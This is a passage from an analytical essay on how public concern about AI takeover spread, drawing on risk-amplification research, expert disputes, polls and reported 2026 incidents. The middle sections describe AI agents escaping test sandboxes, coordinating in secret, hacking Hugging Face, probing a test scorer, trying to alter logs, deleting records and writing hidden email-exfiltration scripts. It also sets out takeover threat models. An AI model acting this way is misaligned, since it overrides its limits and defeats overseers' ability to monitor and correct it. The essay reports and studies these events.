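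In 2023 critics more often objected that there was no evidence for the risk. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat and no evidence for one. He thought looking for risks that might never exist distracted people from systems already used in policing, job interviews and passport control, which had proved inaccurate and prejudiced. The Living Library reproduces similar comments from that summer. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the fear "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that ghost stories were contagious and that there was no more evidence for existential risk than in 1950.

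Whittaker was right that no machine had ever taken power from people. But the argument that machines might take over also depends on evidence that they can become very capable, and there was far more of that in 2023 than in 1950, when no computer could hold a conversation. Her remark about ghost stories implies that fear spreads because people enjoy it, which could explain the amplification of a true warning just as well as a false one.

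Sharkey's point about distraction could hold even if the danger is real, because regulators have limited time. In the Zurich experiments, alarming headlines did not reduce readers' worry about present harms, but the experiments did not study legislators, who can take up far fewer issues than the public can worry about.

Both the critics and those who warned had interests. LeCun worked for a company that was releasing powerful models, and Hinton no longer worked for one. But LeCun also gave reasons, chiefly that systems trained to predict text lacked the understanding and planning that a takeover would require. Quoting only "preposterously ridiculous" weakens his message in the same way that newspapers weakened Wiener's.

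Expert disagreement about takeover has kept the subject in the news, but it is unclear whether it has raised or lowered concern. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation asked five experts that question, and three said no. A reader could conclude that the danger is probably not real, or be alarmed that two of the five would not rule it out.

### Doubt as a political tool

In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, the risk researcher Seth Baum asked whether anyone might promote doubt about superintelligence for political reasons. He drew on the tobacco industry's campaign against evidence that smoking causes cancer, and on similar campaigns over global warming and industrial chemicals. He thought the existing scepticism was mostly honest intellectual debate, but that large companies could have a strong financial reason to play down the danger and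 avoid regulation. He expected a campaign of doubt by them to work well because the subject is uncertain and there are already many sincere sceptics to quote.

The comparison with tobacco has a weakness. Cigarette makers disputed deaths that doctors had counted, and their own scientists had privately accepted the link with smoking. Nobody has such figures for machine takeover, so it is much harder to show that a sceptic is being dishonest. Proof would require documents in which a company or official accepted the danger in private while denying it in public.

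In 2025 the most powerful opponents of the warning were members of the US government. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but the best models of several companies were performing about equally well.

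Sacks's evidence was relevant to that prediction, though a single year could not settle it. It had no bearing on whether people could control very capable machines, a problem that would exist whether one company built them or five did. "Doomer" also groups people who expect certain death with those who consider a 5% risk worth reducing. By late 2025 the word was familiar enough for Karanam to use it, in quotation marks, when reporting the University College London survey of AI researchers.

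In October Sacks accused Anthropic, whose head had signed the 2023 statement, of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would suit it. This reverses Baum's charge by treating the alarm as the political tool. Both accusations are plausible, because companies can profit from having no rules or from rules that exclude competitors. Sacks, a venture capitalist before he entered government, was speaking for an administration that wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so his motives are as open to question as Anthropic's.

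## Accidents, warning signs and ripple effects

Sacks could answer Anthropic's warnings by questioning its motives, but that response doesn't work for an accident. Neri and Cozman found that experts rather than disasters drove concern about AI up to 2018. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. They injured nobody, but by November OpenAI had paused some of its research, 15 American states had demanded an explanation, and California had sued.

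### Why an event that kills nobody can matter

Kasperson and colleagues explained such responses by signal value, meaning what an event seems to foretell. A simplified calculation shows that responding strongly to a harmless event can be rational. Suppose an onlooker thinks it 90% likely that a new kind of machine will have a serious mishap once in 1,000 years, and 10% likely that it will have one every ten years. She should then put the chance of a mishap at about 1% a year. If one happens in the first year, she should become about 92% confident in the higher rate, and her estimate should rise to about 9% a year. This calculation does not depend on how many people were hurt. A train crash changes her expectations far less because railways have a long record.

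The calculation assumes that the mishap is more likely if the machine is dangerous than if it is safe. A mishap that is equally likely either way should not change her estimate, however much it frightens her.

Kasperson and colleagues listed five kinds of event with potentially high signal value and suggested, but did not test, the message people might take from each. Each kind of event now has a rough equivalent in AI.

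| Event in the 1988 list | Message people may take from it | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A report that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | The news that AI agents had attacked a company on their own |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google (2023); Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic (2026) |
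| News that waste has spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | Agents leave the test environments that should contain them |
| Scientists dispute whether a study is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard | Researchers disagree in public about extinction |
| Regulators say a contaminant poses very little risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people who will be harmed | Officials dismiss the warnings or tell people not to worry |

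The hazardous waste site is the closest match. A little waste in a neighbour's field may do no harm, but it shows that the barrier failed after the managers had promised it would hold. California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The ozone comparison is weaker because scientists could measure the thinning of the ozone layer year by year. The July attack showed that something was possible but gave no one a quantity to track.

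### Resignations

Hinton vouched for Google when he left, so people probably took his departure to mean that one of the technology's creators had become afraid of it, which is closer to the first row than the second.

Later departures fit the second row better. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that AI companies had little obligation to share what they knew about the risks. They asked for the right to warn the public.

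In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his equity vested, so leaving cost him money. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment here means making such systems do what people intend. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the reply.

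The 1988 list assumes that an official resigns because the institution will not admit the danger. Here a senior colleague who stayed admitted it in the same way, so readers had little reason to conclude that Anthropic's staff were hiding the risk. The exchange fits the third row better, because Hubinger was saying that the people in charge did not know how to keep control. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best, which left readers to wonder why it was building the systems at all.

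### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The software developer Simon Willison noted that about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, according to *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian-language Denar.mk article based on a *Science Focus* report.

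The attack ended on 13 July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and announced two days later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents on any day of the attack, but it did not detect them until the attack was over, which illustrates Wiener's point about the off switch.

Other disclosures followed. Anthropic reported four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly left models connected to the internet during security tests. In one, a model attacked a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. OpenAI published six more cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026: *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four that involved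 financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026: *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 18 November it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but had never run them.

Agents had exceeded their instructions before these cases. In December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Their report seems to have caused much less alarm, perhaps because no other company came forward as a victim.

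In 2026 much of the press tied the incidents to loss of control. Ruiz titled a newsletter item *Did OpenAI lose control?*, and IBTimes UK linked the July attack to the "AI takeover warning" of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told CBS he thought it was the first time "something quite autonomous" had done such a thing.

The incidents may also have led to more reports of others. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Part of the rise may reflect an increase in incidents. But OpenAI's announcement fell in the middle of that period, and people who have just read about a rogue agent are more likely to notice and report another.

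### Takeover, poor security or a botched test

The most alarming reading is that the July attack was a small loss of control that shows how a large one could happen. Stuart Russell told a conference in India in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well as breaking into Hugging Face. He asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved similarly could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His claim was about what such a swarm would be capable of, so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover had happened by late 2027.

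The July attack does support one part of the argument that machines could take over. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while pursuing a task people had set them. The attack may not refute Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions derive from its programmer's, but it shows that this gives little protection, since OpenAI did not foresee what its own instructions would lead to.

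The attack fits poorly with another part of the argument, Bostrom's expectation that a dangerous machine would behave well while it was weak. These agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, and they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct much of what they did. This is reassuring if future systems also reveal their faults early. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, doubts that they will. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post giving her personal views, she called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, thinks models could become much better at hiding their activities within 6 to 12 months.

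Some state officials treated the attack as a security failure. Brenna Bird, the attorney general of Iowa, said in a statement that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool got into other companies' networks. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, contrasted "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" with what he saw as the predictable result of a company culture that put growth before safety. This weakened the symbolic content of the signal, but by naming a culprit he strengthened its value-related content. The New Jersey radon disputes suggest that having a culprit can matter a good deal.

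Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. People who heard only Bonta's phrase could easily imagine 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

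The mildest interpretation is that the companies made mistakes in running tests. Willison called the attack on Hugging Face accidental. This fits several of Anthropic's cases well, since a model told to attack a fictional company is still carrying out the exercise when it reaches a real one because somebody left a connection open. It fits the July attack less well. OpenAI had not asked the agents to communicate with one another or to alter records, and their efforts to hide what they had done suggest that they did more than attack the wrong target.

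Retellings have blurred the agents' aim, which matters for choosing between these readings. Russell said that they broke into Hugging Face to steal information that would help them do well on a test, and *Hindustan Times* compared them to students looking for an answer key. The investigators judged in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An agent that investigates whatever is judging it is stranger than a student who wants the answers, and closer to what people who fear takeover describe.

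OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Duvenaud still complained that outsiders had received only limited access.

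Comparing what the readings predict is a better way to choose between them than arguing over the word "rogue". If faulty tests were to blame, the incidents should mostly stop once the companies fix their connections. If poor security was to blame, better containment should be enough. If Russell is right, containment will keep failing as the models improve. OpenAI had further trouble after it strengthened its safeguards, which counts against the mildest reading, but a few months is too short to tell which of the other two is right.

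### How far the ripples spread

The first ripple effects were on the companies. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training a second time, after agents had again escaped a sealed environment and probed government websites, as Ruiz reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A delay costs a company money and helps its rivals, so these decisions are better evidence of worry than a signature on a letter, though they also protect a company that expects to end up in court.

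Other businesses reacted too. *Hindustan Times* cites reports that several American banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. It also describes draft guidance from India's central bank that calls for human oversight of models and a way to shut them down. The central bank published that draft on 24 June, before the attack, so it cannot be a ripple effect.

The attorneys general of 15 states then demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. The state argues that unsafe testing was a public nuisance and that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026)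 reported that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the OpenAI foundation and the OpenAI company would owe $200,000 each, a trivial amount for a firm of that size. A court might count violations differently, but the larger threat is probably an order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

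In a separate incident in June, an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed non-public data from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected.

California and New York passed their laws on advanced AI in September and December 2025, before the agents' attack in July. The California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. One category of incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the July attack would not have counted in that category. Legislators defined the category by the harm caused, whereas the public response to the attack depended on what it seemed to foretell.

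At the end of September President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House, where they signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He called it a constitution for policing themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it does little to restrain the companies. But the government now wanted a public ceremony about AI safety, though its vice-president had mocked worries about the subject the year before.

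### Damping the signal, and a false alarm

Trump did more to damp the signal than to pass it on. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, he has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing development because he fears China would gain an advantage. His argument about China leaves Russell's question unanswered. A person could accept that the machines may escape control and still think it worse for China to build them first, but listeners who believe the warnings are a hoax don't have to weigh one risk against the other.

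The damping does not seem to have persuaded most people. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 67% of American adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, though some of them would presumably disapprove of his handling of any issue.

Members of his own administration sent different signals in November. On Thursday 12 November Microsoft's email service failed, the next day a communications fault grounded flights across the country, and on Monday several large banks had trouble. Vice-President JD Vance said that friends had been asking whether to build bunkers or store food and water, which exposed more people to the idea. He told them no, but added that people had to be "prepared for everything", as quoted in PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026).

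That evening Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said on Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed "SI", Trump's term for AI, was overwhelming older systems by rewriting code faster than they could cope with. Mullin said this made sense to him. He also said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and that his cyber agency considered the failures unrelated.

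The known causes were ordinary. According to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026), officials traced the flight groundings to an upgrade of an ageing network, and Microsoft said that its failure was unrelated to AI agents. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

The theory was presented as more certain as it spread. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026), a *Newsweek* article, made clear that the theory came from someone Mullin had spoken to. The headline of a *Fortune* article, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), presented an official's speculation as an admission. The summary printed with the *Fortune* article attributed the words "I believe that it's the SI" to Mullin, a cabinet secretary, although he had been quoting an unnamed contact's guess.

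Heavy coverage of the July attack probably gave Mullin's theory an audience it would not have had a year earlier. But the outages should not have changed anyone's estimate of the danger, since routers and banking software failed long before there were AI agents. The outages also had little to do with takeover, because Mullin was describing fragile old systems, not machines that escape control.

### Cyber security or control?

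Polls of Americans that autumn suggest that fear of hacking spread more widely than fear of takeover. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH reported in October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Smaller majorities saw a high risk of lost jobs (65%) and of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%). Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

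Far more people express concern about human survival when the question is milder. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two results can both be right, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger without considering it a high risk. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were much more worried about misuse by people.

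The *Los Angeles Times* article reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, was most afraid that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said people related to it. He did not seem to think the film was a reason to dismiss the danger.

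These figures don't show that the July attack raised concern, because most of the questions have no earlier answers to compare with. In the one comparison Quinnipiac published, 53% thought in September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Fear of AI was also high before the attack. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that in a Chapman University survey carried out in the spring, AI harming the political process already ranked third among Americans' fears and AI hurting the economy seventh. But the Chapman fears concern institutions and the Quinnipiac question concerns daily life, so neither is a good measure of fears about human survival.

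Authorities with legal power have mostly acted on the narrower danger. California's case relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and Australia's investigators are looking for exposed data. A court can order OpenAI to secure its tests without considering whether anyone could control a much more capable system. Reagan's officials narrowed the problem similarly after the film *WarGames*.

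In September a scientific panel appointed by the United Nations defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition the July attack was at least a temporary loss of control, since nobody at OpenAI directed or constrained the agents while it lasted. The same month President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway announced a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They want governments to require tests before release and to bar from the market any system that fails tests of safety and control, a law that would cover even models that had never broken into anything.

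## Whether messengers or machines explain the rise in concern

Concern about machine takeover was widespread before any AI agent broke into a company, so the incidents of 2026 cannot fully explain it. Since 2014, famous people, campaigners and company heads had begun to repeat the warning, and machines had become much more capable. Because these changes happened at the same time, people who follow the debate disagree about which mattered more, and some doubt that the social amplification framework can help to decide.

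### Four readings of the rise

Many people who take the danger seriously see the rise in concern as a correction. They think that Wiener and Good made arguments that deserved an answer, that journalists and researchers met those arguments with jokes or silence, and that the public has only recently heard them properly. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public arguments about risk, takes its title from a principle that supports this view. According to this principle, the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. If that is right, critics could not dismiss takeover merely by calling it improbable.

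Others think the risk is exaggerated and that this draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The same paper quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the case at length that year in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argue that making the risk of extinction a global priority would take some attention away from other problems, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to notice. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone, but they compare the argument for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it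 is.

Richards and colleagues also expect advance warning, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and would keep depending on them until mines, factories and power stations ran themselves. People could intervene at each step towards such an economy.

Some critics add that people benefit from raising the alarm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They accuse figures such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of "strategic opportunism" that brings them attention, political power and venture capital. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats a related charge that talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. But companies can also profit from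 true warnings, so such gains do not show that anyone exaggerated the risk.

Explanations of the rise in concern can also easily name the wrong beneficiaries. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice-President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But in Paris in 2025, Vance had mocked worries about AI safety.

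A simpler explanation is that people became more concerned because the machines improved. Selman explained his colleagues' change of mind after Asilomar this way. If he was right, low concern in 1965 and high concern today could both be sensible responses to the machines of the time, without anyone having distorted the risk.

The remaining reading is a criticism of the framework. A researcher who uses the framework attributes low concern to stations that damped the warning and high concern to stations that amplified it, and these are often the same stations. An account that would have fitted the opposite history equally well only redescribes what happened. This criticism is compatible with any opinion about the rise in concern.

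| Reading | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Correction | Archives show stations receiving the warning and weakening it. People become concerned on hearing the full argument, even if the machines have not changed. |
| Exaggeration | Concern rises and falls with campaigns and company publicity, and present harms lose attention as it rises. |
| Capability | Concern follows what machines can do wherever people use them, and specialists change their minds before the press does. |
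| Redescription | Researchers who use the framework cannot say in advance which way a station will change a message. |

### Thirty years of one newspaper

The longest record of press coverage comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from the more than 3 million articles the *New York Times* had published since January 1986. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One of the concerns was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

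The share of articles that discussed AI fell with the "AI winter" of 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to climb steeply in late 2009, nearly five years before Bostrom's book and Musk's tweet about the book, so famous advocates cannot have started the growth in AI coverage.

Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the growth in coverage unclear. They note that the growth followed a revival of neural networks, which would suggest that the machines caused it, and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel, which would suggest the messengers. Horvitz had chaired that panel, so he was commenting on the possible influence of his own work. A single article seems unlikely to have raised coverage for six years. But the best-known success of the new networks, in recognizing photographs, came only in 2012, after the growth began, so progress in the machines does not fully explain the timing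 either.

Articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled as a share of AI articles between the 1980s and the years before 2016. They were still rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. If such errors were equally common throughout the period, they would hide part of a rise rather than create one. A bigger weakness is that the figure for the 1980s must depend on very few articles, so a handful more would change the multiple considerably.

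Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009.

There is less evidence from the decades that matter most to the correction reading. The newspaper offered only short abstracts for 1956 to 1986. Forty of them mention AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mention robots, a word that usually meant missiles in the 1950s. Abstracts cannot show whether editors received a warning and turned it down. Wiener's abandoned 1949 essay is better evidence on that question, but it is only one case.

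Fast and Horvitz also tested whether the trend held outside the newspaper. They trained software on the workers' labels and ran it on posts about AI on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. Concern about loss of control became more common there in much the same way. The trend is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one newsroom, but Reddit users read and share news stories, so the two records are not independent.

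Neri and Cozman found that talk of existential risk jumped on Twitter in late 2014. Taken with that finding, the dates suggest that progress in AI probably began the growth in coverage, and that well-known people later changed what much of the public discussion of risk was about. Neither record is enough to establish that the discussion would not have changed without them.

### What retelling does by itself

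Repetition alone can strengthen or weaken a warning. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) tested this with triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six news articles that gave different views of triclosan. She then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

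In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second conversation, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Speakers were more likely to pass on alarming statements than reassuring ones, so the messages became more negative as they became shorter.

The more dangerous people thought triclosan was, the more they tended to keep the alarming statements and drop the reassuring ones. The correlation was modest (0.25), and Moussaïd and colleagues measured these opinions after the conversations, so what people had said may have influenced the opinions they reported.

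A listener's opinion also moved towards the message. If opinions run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and the message is scored by the share of its judgements that are negative, the rule is:

new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (message − old opinion)

The experiment's estimate of *s*, the strength of influence, was about 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.2 and hears a message of 0.8 ends at 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.47. The warning has more than doubled her concern, but she is still slightly on the reassuring side of the midpoint, so her retelling will tend to be a little milder than the message she heard. If the next listener also starts at 0.2, the message weakens further.

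Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains with this rule and found that, after enough retellings, the original wording hardly mattered. The message drifted towards what the group had believed beforehand, even if it had first supported the opposite view. (As printed, the formula for how speakers alter a message has worried speakers adding reassurance, but the results make sense only if they add alarm.) The volunteers in their experiment were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which helps to explain why the messages they passed on became more alarming.

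Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether the kind of risk affects how negative messages become as people pass them on. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, into 14 chains, half of which discussed nuclear power and half food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements and wrote a message for the next person. Across the chains, 74% of the statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The messages about nuclear power became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about additives did not.

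Each chain split in two at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message. This cut the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20% but did not significantly reduce the proportion of negative statements about nuclear power. With only seven chains on each topic, Jagiello and Hills could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who knew more about a topic beforehand changed their opinions less.

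Psychologists call nuclear power a dread risk, meaning one that is uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary and catastrophic. Machine takeover has all four features. People who think concern about takeover is exaggerated could therefore cite these results as evidence that alarm can grow without anybody intending it or profiting from it, a point they seldom make.

But if dread alone made warnings grow in retelling, those of the 1950s and 1960s should have grown too. Simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues suggest they might not have because listeners who already thought the idea far-fetched would have made it sound more so with each retelling. The same process could have weakened the warning in 1960 and amplified it in 2023, after enough people had started to take it seriously. This is a conjecture, because nobody measured what editors or scientists believed before they heard from Wiener.

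Reassurance can also spread faster than a true warning. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players connected in networks could send one another safe or danger signals while a "disaster" might be approaching. Safe signals spread faster, even when they were false. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round of play, but true warnings spread further in later rounds.

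Those players learned from disasters in the game, whereas nobody has lived through a takeover. If the comparison holds at all, it suggests that the lack of a risk event before 2026 would have favoured reassurance, whatever the real danger was.

Press coverage can affect perceived risk more than the machine's performance does, at least over a few minutes. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, a 2026 experiment on AI health advice, compared coverage that stressed risks with coverage that stressed benefits. This difference in coverage accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk that the other factors left unexplained. Whether the system did better than expected accounted for about 7%, and perceived risk fell when it did. Good medical advice is weak evidence about takeover, though, and a capable machine may make people less worried about bad advice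 but more worried about takeover.

All these volunteers discussed soap, power stations or health advice in calm conditions. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study, found that stress weakens this amplification, so people in a real emergency may behave differently.

### Whether the alarm crowds out present harms

Researchers have directly tested one prediction of the exaggeration reading. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three Zurich experiments, run between February and June 2024. Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, except in a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

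The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised concern about AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, with 3,000 people, they lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. The second result is therefore weak evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms.

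The experiments cannot settle the argument that Richards and colleagues made, which was mostly about regulators, researchers and funders. Bareis and colleagues list signs that the warning reached officials: Ursula von der Leyen quoted it, a 2024 California bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. These signs do not show that officials neglected other dangers. When von der Leyen quoted the warning, the European Union was finishing an AI Act whose main duties concern uses such as hiring and policing. The British House of Lords heard the same warnings and concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

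A better test of whether concern about machine takeover distracts from other harms of AI would compare budgets, grants and parliamentary time before and after 2023. The case for distraction would be much stronger if money for research on biased algorithms or surveillance fell as money for research on controlling superhuman machines rose.

### How many people worry about takeover

Polls in 2026 leave little doubt that Americans worry about AI in general. In the October poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September, found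 that people wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. They were optimistic about its uses in science and worried about jobs.

Those answers do not measure how many people fear takeover. A truck driver, for example, can want slower development because she fears losing her job. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that job loss worries the public more than it worries AI experts.

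Some polls have asked about humanity's survival or about losing control of AI:

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2015 | The rise of AI is a threat to humanity | About 1 in 3 |
| United States, 2015 (Chapman University) | They were afraid or very afraid of AI, autonomous robots and similar technologies | 26% |
| Various polls, 2023 to 2025 | They were concerned about losing control of AI | Around 60% |
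| United States, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| United States, autumn 2026 (ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos) | There was a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Fast and Horvitz cite the British poll, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives the figure of around 60%. The 2015 British figure can't be soundly compared with Quinnipiac's or Ipsos's, because the questions and countries differ. The first comparison would suggest that fear had more than doubled, and the second that it had not changed. Concern about takeover has probably risen since 2015, but the available polls don't show by how much. A pollster could measure the change cheaply by putting the 2015 questions to a new sample.

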